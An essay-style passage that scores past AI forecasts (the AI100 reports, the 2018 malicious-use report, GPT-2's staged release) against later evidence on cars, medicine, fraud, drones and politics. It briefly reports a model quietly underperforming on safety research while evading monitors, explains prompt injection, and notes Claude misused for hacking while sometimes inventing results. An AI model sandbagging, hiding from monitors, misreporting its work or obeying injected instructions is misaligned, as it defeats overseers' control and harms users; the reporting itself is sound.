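Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, reported more than 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025, up from none in 2016, all in a few American cities. Rodney Brooks, a member of the 2016 panel, separately predicted that driverless taxis would reach 50 of the 100 largest cities no earlier than 2028, and the 2021 annotators quoted him. If the taxis reach that many cities soon after 2028, the panel's claim that self-driving transport would be "commonplace" by 2030 will narrowly come true.

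The panel expected much more to follow from self-driving cars, including a city in which "traffic jams and parking challenges become obsolete". According to the traffic-data company INRIX, the typical American driver lost 43 hours to congestion in 2024, one hour more than in 2023. Self-driving cars might not reduce this figure even if everyone used them. The panel wrote in its transport chapter that empty cars travelling to their next passenger, and people's greater willingness to travel, might increase the total distance driven. The sentence about traffic jams comes from the overview, where the panel wrote more confidently than in the chapter.

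The 2016 report also predicted that city-dwellers would own fewer cars. US census figures show that more than nine in ten American households still had at least one in 2023. The annotators cited Amara's law in defence, which says that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. That may turn out to be right about cars, but the prediction was for 2030, which is still the short run.

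*Artificial Intelligence and life in 2030* says that changes in the typical city by 2030 are "likely to include flying vehicles". Six pages later, it says that the panel does not expect flying quadcopters to become a common means of transport by then. The two statements are consistent if the first is about drones that carry parcels, but most readers would think of vehicles that carry people.

The panel's predictions about home robots were more cautious and have been more accurate. It predicted that the cost of reliable machinery would limit commercial robots to narrowly defined jobs. The strongest challenge to that prediction so far comes from the robotics company 1X, which began taking orders in October 2025 for a $20,000 general-purpose household robot. 1X planned to have a human operator guide the robot remotely through chores it could not yet do, which supports the panel's view of how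 difficult such robots are to develop.

The panel also predicted that special-purpose robots would deliver packages and clean offices, but it did not specify how many robots or in how many places. Robots were already carrying goods in some hotels and warehouses in 2016. A handful of delivery robots on a university campus could fulfill the prediction or fall far short of it, depending on how one reads it.

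### Clinics, schools and police

An American Medical Association survey found that 66% of doctors used some form of AI in 2024, up from 38% a year earlier. The panel had expected software to help with diagnosis by matching a patient's symptoms to known diseases under a doctor's supervision. Much of the use was instead for paperwork, such as writing up visits. Use is growing, as the panel predicted, but it is debatable whether this is the kind of use the panel meant.

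The 2016 panel thought the next fifteen years would "probably not bring fully automated radiology", but expected software to start sorting urgent scans from routine ones and giving second opinions. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorized more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI. Most were for radiology, and those generally assist a radiologist. The 2021 annotators added a reason for caution that the panel had missed. Two copies of the same program, trained on the same images from different random starting points, could disagree about the same patient, with one diagnosing pneumonia and the other an enlarged heart.

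In education, the panel predicted that the use of "intelligent tutors and other AI technologies" would expand significantly in classrooms and homes. It was right about the expansion. Pew Research Center found that 26% of American teenagers had used ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024, twice the share of the year before. The panel had described specialised software that gives hints to a pupil stuck on a mathematics problem, and it said schools were slow to buy such software because they lacked money and evidence that it worked. Teenagers avoided both obstacles by using a general chatbot on their own. The Pew figure does not show whether they learned more, since pupils can also use a chatbot to do their homework for them.

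The panel predicted that cities would "rely heavily" on predictive policing, which uses software to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them. That prediction has fared badly. The Los Angeles police, among the best-known users, stopped using the program PredPol in 2020, and Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing the same year. The panel had anticipated objections, warning that such tools might target innocent people and repeat old biases. But it assumed that careful deployment could win public trust, and did not consider that a city might stop using the tools.

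The predictions about cameras and drones have held up better. By 2021 the annotators found AI surveillance in wide use around the world, and they stressed its harms much more than the 2016 panel had. They also mentioned new limits on police use of face recognition, which they attributed more to distrust of the police than to distrust of AI.

The chapter on low-resource communities argued that relying more on AI "may well result in a reduction in discrimination overall", because programs are "inherently more easily audited than humans". The annotators disagreed with the reason. They wrote that a program is easier to open up than a brain, but people can be asked what they are doing, and many learned systems seem to have no meaningful justification to give. Auditing is still not easy. In 2026, OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect a model that was quietly doing worse work on safety research.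 Companies and governments may still find ways to make automated decisions fairer, but they cannot assume that programs will be easy to inspect.

### Work and entertainment

The panel's best claim about the economy was that AI would "likely replace tasks rather than jobs in the near term". The title Lorica gave the interview with Thompson in October 2026 makes nearly the same claim. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 American layoffs blamed on AI in the 42 months to that October, or about 5,000 a month, while American employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month. But layoffs are an incomplete measure, because a company can also cut jobs by not replacing people who leave. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) links to an article about new dashboards that track how the use of AI is changing employment and job growth. These should make the panel's claim easier to score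 in 2030.

The panel made an exception for drivers, saying that AI was "poised to replace people" who drive taxis and trucks. In 2021 the annotators judged that fears of widespread labour-market disruption had been premature. A driverless taxi service that operates in a few cities has not replaced taxi drivers as an occupation, although it may have started to.

In entertainment, the panel expected people's conversations with robots and other systems to become "progressively more human-like" and the systems to develop emotion and empathy, or at least appear to. Software could hold such conversations before robots could. By 2021 the annotators identified large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, as the source of the most human-like writing, and warned that it was hard to keep chatbots from behaving badly. The lawsuits over the deaths of young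 users of Character.AI later showed how serious that problem could be.

The panel was also right that amateurs would get tools for making high-quality music and video. It expected them to direct an avatar or an app, but they can now describe the result they want in a sentence or two.

### The score

| Domain | Claim | 2021 annotation | Position by 2026 | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transportation | Self-driving transport is commonplace | Change will be gradual | Over 250,000 paid Waymo rides a week (April 2025) | On course (doubtful) |
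| Transportation | Traffic jams and parking trouble disappear | Warns against seeing AI as a panacea | 43 hours lost per typical US driver (2024) | Wrong |
| Transportation | City-dwellers own fewer cars | Long-term effects are still far off | Over 90% of US households have a car (2023) | Off course |
| Transportation | Changes include flying vehicles | None | Depends on whether parcel drones count | Too vague (doubtful) |
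| Home and service robots | Robots deliver packages and clean offices | Important progress | Some do, but the panel set no quantity | Too vague (doubtful) |
| Home and service robots | Robots stay limited to narrow jobs | New home uses had still not appeared | A general household robot went on sale for $20,000 (2025), with remote human help | On course |
| Healthcare | Software helps doctors to make decisions | Adoption has sped up | 66% of US doctors use some AI (2024) | On course (doubtful) |
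| Healthcare | Radiology is not fully automated | Diagnoses can vary with random starting points | Over 1,000 authorized AI devices, mostly assisting radiologists (2025) | On course |
| Education | Use of AI tutors expands significantly | AI could help students find the right video | 26% of US teenagers used ChatGPT for schoolwork (2024) | Already true |
| Education | Computers do not fully replace teachers | None | Teachers still run classrooms | On course |
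| Low-resource communities | AI helps to meet poor communities' needs | Winning trust is more than persuasion | No agreed measure of success | Too vague |
| Low-resource communities | Relying on AI reduces discrimination | Explaining decisions has proved hard | Auditing is still difficult | Off course |
| Public safety and security | Cities rely heavily on predictive policing | More people are raising concerns | Los Angeles and Santa Cruz dropped it (2020) | Off course (doubtful) |
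| Public safety and security | Cities rely heavily on smart cameras and drones | AI surveillance is widespread | No sign of a general retreat | On course |
| Employment and workplace | AI replaces tasks more than whole jobs | Large disruption not yet evident | About 5,000 US layoffs a month blamed on AI | Already true |
| Employment and workplace | AI replaces taxi and truck drivers | Fears were premature | Driverless taxis in a few cities (2025) | Off course (doubtful) |
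| Entertainment | Conversation with machines becomes human-like | Language models lead, but are hard to control | Companion chatbots have a mass market | Already true |
| Entertainment | Amateurs easily make high-quality media | None | Tools work from a written description | Already true |

Four of the panel's claims are already true, six are on course, four are off course, one is wrong and three are too vague to score. Excluding the vague ones, 10 of 15 claims (two-thirds) are true or on course.

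Six of the marks are doubtful. A harsh marker would say that self-driving cars will still be missing from most cities in 2030, that doctors' paperwork is not decision support, and that "flying vehicles" meant vehicles carrying people, which would make the score 8 out of 16. A generous marker would accept a modest number of delivery robots as enough, count other forms of crime analysis as predictive policing, and expect driverless taxis to spread fast enough to displace many drivers, which would make it 13 out of 16. Reasonable markers could therefore put the panel's success rate between 50% and 81%.

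The panel's score depends as much on which claims are chosen as on how they are marked. Four of the eighteen depend on the same development, the spread of self-driving vehicles. If those four were counted as one claim and marked off course, the panel would score 9 out of 12. But three of its successes are predictions that something would not happen: no general-purpose home robots, no fully automated radiology and no schools without teachers. Without those three, its original score falls to 7 out of 12.

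A high score doesn't necessarily show foresight. Someone who assumed in 2016 only that software would keep improving and that schools and hospitals would change slowly would have got most of the same marks. The panel went furthest beyond those assumptions in its claims about traffic, car ownership and policing, and those claims have mostly scored poorly.

### Why nobody can calculate a probability score

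Forecasters usually measure their accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability they gave each event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

The 2016 panel wrote "likely" instead of giving probabilities, so its score depends on the probability assigned to that word. Suppose half of the things it called likely happen. If "likely" means 0.7, each success adds 0.3² = 0.09 and each failure adds 0.7² = 0.49, so the average is 0.29. If "likely" means 0.9, each success adds 0.01 and each failure adds 0.81, so the average is 0.41. A coin toss, treated as a forecast of 0.5 every time, would average 0.25, so the panel would be slightly worse than a coin toss on the first reading and much worse on the second.

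If a forecaster gives the same probability p to every event and a share q of them happen, the score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is the penalty for stating the wrong level of confidence. When q is 0.8, readings of 0.7 and 0.9 are equally far off, and both score 0.17. If more than 80% of the claims come true, the 0.9 reading does better. The panel's success rate could be anything from 50% to 81%, so which reading gives it the better score depends on the doubtful marks.

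In 2030, readers will be able to settle the claims that are now on or off course, but the predictions will still lack probabilities. The panel could easily have avoided this problem. Anyone can check Brooks's prediction about driverless taxis because it gives a number of cities and an earliest year, and adding "80% likely" would have taken only two more words.

### What the panel did not foresee

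The panel's largest omission was the general-purpose language model. The panel expected AI to remain a set of specialised tools. Robohub's *What artificial intelligence will look like in 2030* quotes Peter Stone, the panel's chair, as predicting that "specialized AI applications will become both increasingly common and more useful by 2030". By 2026 people could use a single model for tutoring, summarising doctors' notes, programming and companionship.

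The panel correctly predicted that tutoring would expand, that people would converse with machines and that amateurs would make better media, but it imagined a separate product for each. In practice, the same kind of model improved all three, so they advanced together. This affects how much credit the panel deserves for these predictions.

The panel could hardly have named the technology, because it depends on the transformer, which researchers introduced in 2017. The panel did notice that deep learning was making "significant inroads" into language. But it listed language processing as one of eleven "hot" research areas and did not suggest that it might transform the others. Five years later the annotators wrote that those inroads had become some of the most dramatic advances in AI, and named GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020.

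The assumption of gradual progress has also held up poorly. Stanford HAI reported in 2026 that the leading models had gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI. Tests that were supposed to challenge AI for years now do so only for months. According to Stanford HAI, the third AI100 panel found that AI had "outrun both expectations and governance". A reader in 2016 who expected steady progress in eight separate fields would not have been prepared for this. Still, each new model could be called a small improvement on the one before, and the 2016 panel did allow that small improvements might occasionally have large effects.

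Programming is the clearest gap. The panel discussed toy robots that teach children to code and software that marks students' programming assignments, but did not consider that machines might write the programs. Its examples of workers whom AI might affect were radiologists, truck drivers and gardeners. The jobs that Goldman Sachs saw AI hurting in 2026 were mostly office and creative work, and none involved driving or gardening. The panel also thought that people would concentrate on what machines do less well, "including complex reasoning and creative expression". Machines have since become good at both, and OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture is an example of such reasoning.

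The panel predicted that researchers would return to older forms of AI after deep learning reached its limits. They have returned to one of them, theorem proving, but because of deep learning's success. The panel had observed that this branch of AI, which is based on formal logic, was getting less attention. Language models have revived it, because mathematicians can use a proof-checking program to verify every line of an argument that a model produces.

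### Is there a pattern in the misses?

The panel expected physical machines too early and machines that handle language and code too late. One reason is that a car has to be reliable before anyone can sell it, because a wrong turn can kill someone, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer usually wastes a few seconds of its user's time. Another is that a company can copy software to millions of people overnight but must build every vehicle. The internet also supplied a vast amount of text to learn from, while there was no comparable store of data on how to move through the world. The roboticist Hans Moravec had pointed out in 1988 that it is easier to make computers do well on intelligence tests than to make them see and move like a one-year-old.

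The panel knew most of this. It wrote that robotics had gained little from deep learning so far because the necessary data were hard to collect, and it warned against underestimating the difficulty of building reliable hardware. It followed its own advice in the chapter on home robots, where its forecast has held up, but mostly failed to do so in the chapter on transport. So a general bias in favour of physical machines cannot be the whole explanation.

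The panel appears to have mostly projected each field's recent pace forward, which is often the best method available but fails when the pace changes. Self-driving cars had gone from failing in the desert in 2004 to driving on city streets eight years later, and the panel expected progress to continue at that speed. Home robots had spread slowly for fifteen years, and although the panel saw signs that this would change, it still expected them to be limited to narrow jobs. It also expected language software to keep improving steadily. Home robots have remained limited so far, but progress on self-driving cars slowed and progress on language software sped up.

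Neither explanation fits predictive policing or discrimination. In Santa Cruz, the city council could make the forecast wrong by voting against the software, whether or not it worked. Nearly all the obstacles the panel identified were ones that developers and officials could overcome with better design, more money or fewer rules. The panel gave little consideration to the possibility that people might understand a system well enough and still reject it.

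The evidence for any pattern is thin, since it comes from a few domains and much of it concerns self-driving cars. It could also weaken before 2030. If driverless taxis reach most large cities in the next four years, the panel will have been roughly right about when they would become common, and its main mistake about transport will have been expecting them to get rid of traffic.

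## Workshop and scenarios: the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI

On 19 and 20 February 2017, 36 people met in Oxford to discuss how someone might use AI to hurt others. The first AI100 panel had published its report on what AI might do for a typical city less than six months earlier. Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk chaired the workshop. It followed Chatham House rules, which let participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it.

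Specialists first gave talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, and small groups then worked on scenarios and possible defences. The next day a smaller group voted on which defences seemed useful and feasible. Brundage and colleagues mention no vote on how likely the threats were.

Brundage and Avin then wrote a draft and sent it to everyone who had attended. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* came out in February 2018. OpenAI, one of the institutions behind it, said it took almost a year of sustained work. Its authors included two researchers from the security company Endgame, a technologist from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for digital rights, and Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of OpenAI, who later co-founded Anthropic. They were a more varied group than the AAAI panel, but nobody at the workshop came from a police force or a bank, which deal with fraud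 every day.

The five-year horizon ended in early 2023. The University of Cambridge's press release, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, extended it to "the next five to ten years". Below, a harm counts as on time if it was happening by early 2023.

### From the properties of AI to three predictions

Brundage and colleagues reasoned from general properties of AI to the attacks it would make easier. AI is dual-use, since a drone that delivers parcels differs little from one that delivers explosives. A trained system can often do a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and more computing power or more copies can often let it do the task more times. AI can exceed human ability, and it lets people act anonymously and at a psychological distance from their victims. New methods spread quickly, often within weeks, and AI systems have weaknesses of their own.

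The authors first predicted that existing threats would expand. Their main example was spear phishing, in which a fraudster studies one person and writes a message to fool them. Such an attack is profitable if p × V > c, where p is the chance of success, V the gain and c the cost. If each attempt takes $50 of labour and one in twenty succeeds, only victims who would yield more than $1,000 are worth targeting. If software cuts the cost to 50 cents, the threshold falls to $10, and almost anyone becomes a target. Attackers would no longer have to choose between a few careful attempts and many crude ones.

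The report also predicted new threats. Few people can imitate a particular stranger's voice, and no team could steer every drone in a large swarm, but software might do both. Attackers could also exploit weaknesses in AI systems, for example by altering a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it.

The report's third prediction was that the typical attack would become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace, and more likely to exploit flaws in AI systems.

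All this would happen "absent the development of adequate defenses". The condition is reasonable, but it makes the predictions hard to refute, because defences may have prevented any harm that doesn't appear.

### A robot's password, a bomb and an arrest

The authors illustrated the argument with short stories about digital, physical and political security. In the digital one, a woman manages a security robot whose maker guarantees that nobody can hack it. Software works out from her online profile that she loves model trains, and criminals use this to get her to open an infected brochure. They steal her password and put it up for sale. Formal proof, which the 2015 research agenda had recommended, would not have helped, because the criminals tricked the woman rather than exploiting a flaw in the robot's code.

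In the physical security scenario, an assassin hides a bomb in a cleaning robot of the same make as those in a government ministry. The robot joins the others, recognises the finance minister and kills her. Investigators find the shop that sold the robot but do not find the buyer.

The political story is about a man who is angry about corruption, writes long complaints online and buys materials for a protest. Police arrest him at work because a computer system has labelled him a threat, and an officer tells him that he can't argue with 99.9% accuracy. But a system that accurate can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. If 100 people in a country of 10 million were planning violence, and the system classified 99.9% of people correctly, it would flag nearly all of the 100 along with about 10,000 harmless people, so roughly 99% of those flagged would be innocent.

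Stories like these can show that existing technology could lead to serious harm, and where safeguards are missing. In the second story, the ministry does not check which robots enter the building, and its officials could fix that without knowing how likely an attack is.

The scenarios cannot show how often the attacks they describe will happen. A plot that requires five steps, each with an 80% chance of success, has only a 33% chance of succeeding overall. Brundage and colleagues warned that the scenarios were not "definitive forecasts" and that some might not be technically possible within five years.

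The blog post *What's missing from the Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence report?* (2018) still objected that the report kept calling things "plausible" without weighing probability against impact, as security professionals do. The objection is fair. The report's authors knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, so they had no frequencies to use. But they cited a survey in which 62% of respondents at Black Hat, a security conference, expected such attacks within twelve months, and they could have asked their own 36 participants similar questions.

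### Four recommendations and a question about openness

The authors made four recommendations. The first was that policymakers work closely with technical researchers. The second was that AI researchers take the dual-use nature of their work seriously and warn the relevant people when they foresee a harmful use. The third was to borrow good practices from fields with more experience of misuse, above all computer security. One such practice is red teaming, in which an organization has experts attack its own systems to find flaws. The fourth was to bring more kinds of people into the discussion.

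These proposals are modest, and Alan Smeaton, a computer scientist at Dublin City University, doubted that anyone could do much more. He told Silicon Republic (*State surveillance and automated warfare*, 2018) that the study was "really valuable", but that regulating the uses of AI was impossible because nobody can anticipate what people will do with a new technology.

The most controversial part of the report was about publication. AI researchers usually post their papers, and often their code, for anyone to use. Brundage and colleagues asked whether some results should be published late, in part or not at all. They suggested assessing the risks of sensitive work before publishing it, or sharing it only among trusted organizations. They also described "central access", in which people use a system over the internet without receiving a copy. AI companies now sell most of their leading models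 this way, which lets them cut off abusive customers but also concentrates power in those companies. Some people at the workshop considered that concentration of power the biggest danger.

The authors stressed the benefits of openness and did not endorse any one scheme. They also warned that companies might use fears of misuse as an excuse for commercial secrecy, and wanted anyone who withheld results to give their reasons publicly. The warning proved justified in 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 with a 98-page technical report that left out the model's size, hardware and training method. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI cited both "the competitive landscape" and safety, so readers could not tell how much each had counted.

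### GPT-2: a test of holding back

OpenAI first tried holding back a model in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 but released only a small version. GPT-2 was a language model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale.

Reactions to OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 differed by profession. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) that academic language researchers were largely negative and many saw the secrecy as a bid for publicity. People who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed the decision, according to a retrospective from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, told VentureBeat that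 withholding the model would hurt students and researchers with few resources and do little to stop malicious people from copying it. Brundage, by then at OpenAI, and his colleague Amanda Askell replied that they were not confident the good uses would outweigh the bad.

The sharpest criticism came from EFF, which had co-released the 2018 report a year earlier. It complained that OpenAI had shown the full model to journalists but not to independent researchers, and had published a list of risks without a rigorous assessment. It also rejected OpenAI's comparison with "responsible disclosure", the practice of keeping a software flaw secret until the software's maker has fixed it. EFF argued that no company can fix the public's tendency to believe fake news, so secrecy would only delay the search for defences.

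Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, also found the comparison with software weak, but this led them towards more caution. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because they can fix it, but publishing AI research may not help them, since an adequate defence may not exist. Allan Dafoe had helped to write the 2018 report, and this argument limits its advice to borrow from computer security. Whether secrecy helps depends on whether defenders can use the extra time and how soon someone else will make the same discovery, both of which vary from case to case.

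Others quickly caught up with GPT-2. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. One independent researcher, Connor Leahy, planned to publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, but changed his mind after talking to the company and others. OpenAI's partners at Cornell found that 72% of one group of readers considered GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from The New York Times.

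OpenAI released the full model in November 2019, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This does not settle who was right, because misuse may have gone unnoticed, or it may have been rare because the release was slow or GPT-2 was not good enough to be worth misusing. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, a rate the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone.

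Jack Clark defended the exercise to MIT Technology Review as practice. He said the field would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and if it had none, it would have to create them. This is the best argument for what OpenAI did, because it holds even if GPT-2 was harmless. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) added that practice should include measuring the harm done by secrecy as well as by misuse.

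Staged release also depends on nobody leaking the model. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as an online service before releasing the model itself. Someone leaked the model after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### Fraud and hacking: mostly late

AI-assisted fraud began within the report's forecast period, but on a small scale. In 2019 thieves used what an insurer believed was a cloned voice to take €220,000 from a British energy company. The 2018 report also said that chatbots might "eventually masquerade visually as another person in a video chat". In early 2024, a year after the forecast period, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with fake colleagues.

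The prediction about spear phishing could come true only with language models much better than those of 2018. Heiding and colleagues (2024) tested it on 101 people in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. Of those who received messages that AI had researched and written without human help, 54% clicked on the link. The share was the same for messages by human experts and 12% for generic messages. At least in this experiment, AI therefore largely removed the trade-off between the quality and quantity of phishing messages.

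It is much less clear how far criminals have taken advantage of AI. The FBI reported that Americans lost $16.6 billion to internet crime in 2024, a third more than the year before, but this total does not show how much AI contributed. Bengio and colleagues concluded in 2026 that AI-assisted scams, blackmail and fake intimate images were well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remained limited.

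Studies of criminals' conversations suggest that they are adopting AI slowly. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) analysed fraud discussions on the underground forum Dread, sorting them by stage of the crime. AI had become a routine topic in discussions of tools and skills, but the two stages in which fraudsters carry out the crime and collect the proceeds contained only 8 AI events out of more than 1,000. The study found only partial support for the common belief that AI lowers the barriers to cybercrime. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) also found little successful use of AI tools made for criminals, and called the existing research "largely speculative". Forums are an imperfect guide because successful criminals have reasons to keep quiet, but this is the best evidence against the claim that AI would soon turn many more people into capable attackers.

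Skilled attackers have gained more. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that one criminal had used its model Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them. In November 2025 it reported that a group it identified as Chinese state-sponsored had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organizations. Anthropic said Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, although only a few of the break-ins succeeded and the model sometimes invented results. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its models are powerful and that it watches them closely, but few others could have seen the evidence. The Black Hat respondents who expected AI attacks within a year were too early by several years, and so was the 2018 report. The AAAI panel warned in 2009 of malware that learns and reasons but set no date.

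The authors did not foresee the form that attacks on AI systems themselves took. They wrote about altered road signs and corrupted training data, which have mostly remained research topics. The security foundation OWASP ranked prompt injection first in its 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI system reads, such as a web page, so that the system follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's.

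### Drones: on time, but in the hands of armies

The prediction about drones came true soonest and on the largest scale. In August 2018, six months after publication, drones carrying explosives blew up near Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro while he was giving a speech. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, both armies came to use small drones in enormous numbers, and by 2025 Ukrainian officials and outside analysts attributed most battlefield casualties to them.

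People steered nearly all of these drones, so most of the harm did not depend on AI. Brundage and colleagues had anticipated this. They noted that cheap hobby drones had already allowed the Islamic State to attack from the air, and they expected autonomy to matter most where no signal can get through. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the link between drone and pilot, and software now guides some drones over the last stretch to the target. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), Kateryna Bondar estimated that this guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%.

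But these are states at war, and the report had warned especially about terrorists and lone attackers with autonomous weapons. Such attacks have been very rare. Armies have more money and expertise, which may explain part of the difference, but a terrorist who can steer a drone by hand also has little need for a more complicated one.

### Politics: early surveillance, little sign of mass persuasion

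The story of the arrested protester was already close to reality when it was published. Human Rights Watch reported the same month, in *Big Data Fuels Crackdown in Minority Region*, that police in Xinjiang, in western China, were using a system that combined data from cameras, checkpoints and other sources to identify people as potential threats. Officials detained some of them. Of the political harms in the 2018 report on malicious uses, surveillance arguably appeared closest to the predicted time.

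Fake videos of politicians also appeared when the authors expected, but did less damage than they feared. In March 2022 a crude fake showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender, and he denied it almost at once. Two years later, a political consultant sent thousands of voters in New Hampshire a phone message in a cloned version of President Joe Biden's voice, urging them not to vote in the primary. US regulators fined the consultant $6 million. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found that half of the cases involved no intent to deceive. Some candidates, for example, had used AI to translate their speeches. The deceptive ones, they argued, would mostly have been cheap to make without AI. The 2018 authors had conceded that propaganda does not need AI, but they expected cheaper forgery, which does not itself make audiences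 willing to believe a lie, to matter more than it has.

The authors also expected "hyper-personalised" messages to sway voters in close districts. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested this in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. They had GPT-4 write political messages for 8,587 people, tailoring some to the reader's age, politics and other characteristics. The messages changed opinions, but the researchers could not detect any advantage from tailoring. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues compared 24 models and found the most advanced barely more persuasive than much smaller ones.

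Those experiments used single written messages. In the June 2026 study, AI raised far more in donations than professional canvassers, which shows that persuasion can be much stronger in other settings. A campaign that wanted to exploit this would still have to get voters to spend time with its chatbot, and the people most willing to do so may already agree with the campaign.

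## Standing questions: the 2021 report

Brundage and colleagues had to imagine most of the harms in their 2018 report, because few had happened yet. By September 2021, when AI100 published *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*, researchers and journalists had documented many cases of software treating people unfairly. The second AI100 panel built its account of AI's dangers largely on those cases.

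### A wider panel and a new form

Michael Littman, the chair, studies how machines learn from reward, but nine of the 17 panelists had trained mainly outside computer science. Shannon Vallor is a philosopher, Steven Sloman a psychologist and Michael Horowitz a political scientist, while Ifeoma Ajunwa and Karen Levy have degrees in both sociology and law. Four members worked outside North America, compared with two in 2016. The panel started in autumn 2020 and never met in person because of the pandemic.

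The Standing Committee's instructions, titled "Permeating Influences of AI in Everyday Life", covered the whole world instead of North American cities. According to AI100, the committee had picked its two preparatory workshops from more than 100 proposals. Levy and Morgan Currie had each helped organize one of the workshops before joining the panel.

The 2016 panel had written a chapter on each of eight areas of city life. Its successor answered twelve standing questions and two from the workshops:

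| Question, in short | The panel's answer, in short |
|---|---|
| 1. Which pictures show AI's progress? | One picture accompanies each later answer |
| 2. What are the most important advances? | Language and images above all; self-driving cars have disappointed |
| 3. Which open challenges are most inspiring? | Machines that cooperate with people and respect their values |
| 4. How well do we understand human intelligence? | It belongs to groups as well as individuals; consciousness is still a mystery |
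| 5. What are the prospects for more general AI? | Real progress, but still far off |
| 6. How has public opinion changed? | People worry less about robot overlords and more about bias and jobs |
| 7. What should governments do? | Many have strategies, but few have laws |
| 8. What are the roles of universities and companies? | Companies lead, and are drawing researchers out of universities |
| 9. What are the best opportunities? | Helping people to decide, and taking over dull or dangerous tasks |
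| 10. What are the most pressing dangers? | Too much faith in AI, unfair decisions, disinformation and harm to patients |
| 11. How has AI affected work and inequality? | Very little so far |
| 12. Should engineers build in how people think? | Partly; pure learning is running into limits |
| Workshop 1. How should public bodies use AI predictions? | By fitting the software to the institution and the people it affects |
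| Workshop 2. Can AI care for people? | It should support human carers, not replace them |

The question format covered subjects that the city format had left out. Question 10, for example, required the 2021 panel to write a chapter on dangers, which the 2016 report lacked. But most of the questions concern the present, so the 2021 panel made fewer testable predictions.

### Language models and the prospects for general AI

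The panel saw a "major leap" in language processing. Its main example was GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), more than ten times as many as the largest previous language model. Such a model should learn that "book" is more likely than "bicycle" to follow "I really enjoyed reading your…". Nobody has to label the examples, because the right answer is the next word in the text.

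These models could write news stories, poems and computer code that readers often could not tell from human work. But AI100 also reported that the models lacked deep understanding, defied common sense in long passages and sometimes produced racist or sexist text. They beat people on some question-answering tests partly by exploiting accidental patterns in the tests, and did much worse on questions that people naturally ask. The panel thought that using the models well meant finding tasks where their "incomplete mastery still provides value".

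On general AI, the panel reported progress in three abilities: learning without labelled examples, learning new tasks without forgetting old ones, and applying what was learned on one task to another. To illustrate the remaining limits, it noted that DeepMind's method could produce programs that played several different games, but a program trained on Go could play only Go. The panel thought machines might never gain common sense "without being more tightly coupled to the physical world". It gave no dates or probabilities.

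The panel also cited research showing that language models improve predictably with size, following a power law. In the simplest version, the error is k × N^(−α), where N is the model's size and k and α are constants. If α is 0.1, a model ten times larger has an error about 21% lower, and halving the error takes a model about 1,000 times larger, which makes this kind of progress expensive.

The panel mentioned the predictability in part of one sentence and discussed the expense at length. It cited an OpenAI estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs had been doubling about every three and a half months. At that rate it would grow about 145,000-fold in five years, while chips that double in power every two years would improve less than sixfold. The panel called such growth "unsupportable". It added that data were scarce for many problems and that existing systems were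 brittle, and concluded that deep learning's dominance "may be coming to an end".

### Work and governments

The report's answer on work is its best supported, because it relies on national statistics. If machines were replacing workers on a large scale, output per worker should have risen quickly, but in the 2010s it grew exceptionally slowly. In early 2020, the share of Americans of prime working age who had a job was the highest since 2001. Most of the rise in inequality also came before companies made much use of AI.

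The panel accepted that mass unemployment might come eventually, and that companies might use AI to shift income from workers to owners without increasing output. Such a shift would not show up in productivity figures, so the panel's main evidence could not rule it out.

More than 60 countries had started national AI initiatives, but few had passed laws specifically about AI, and only Belgium had legislated on lethal autonomous weapons. Companies and others had published at least 117 sets of AI principles between 2015 and 2020. The panel considered these of limited use unless governments could hold companies to them. It wanted governments to spend more on research and regulation, and suggested assessing an AI system's likely impact beforehand, as builders do with a project's environmental impact. It thought common rules might make industries more consistent on matters such as data use, but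 that it was too early to write them.

AI100 printed this question in two versions. The one in the table of contents is about how governments *should* act, and the one above the full answer is about what they *are doing*. The answer covers some of both. The difference is important because later panels are supposed to repeat the question, and a change in what governments do is different from a change in what experts recommend.

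### The most pressing dangers

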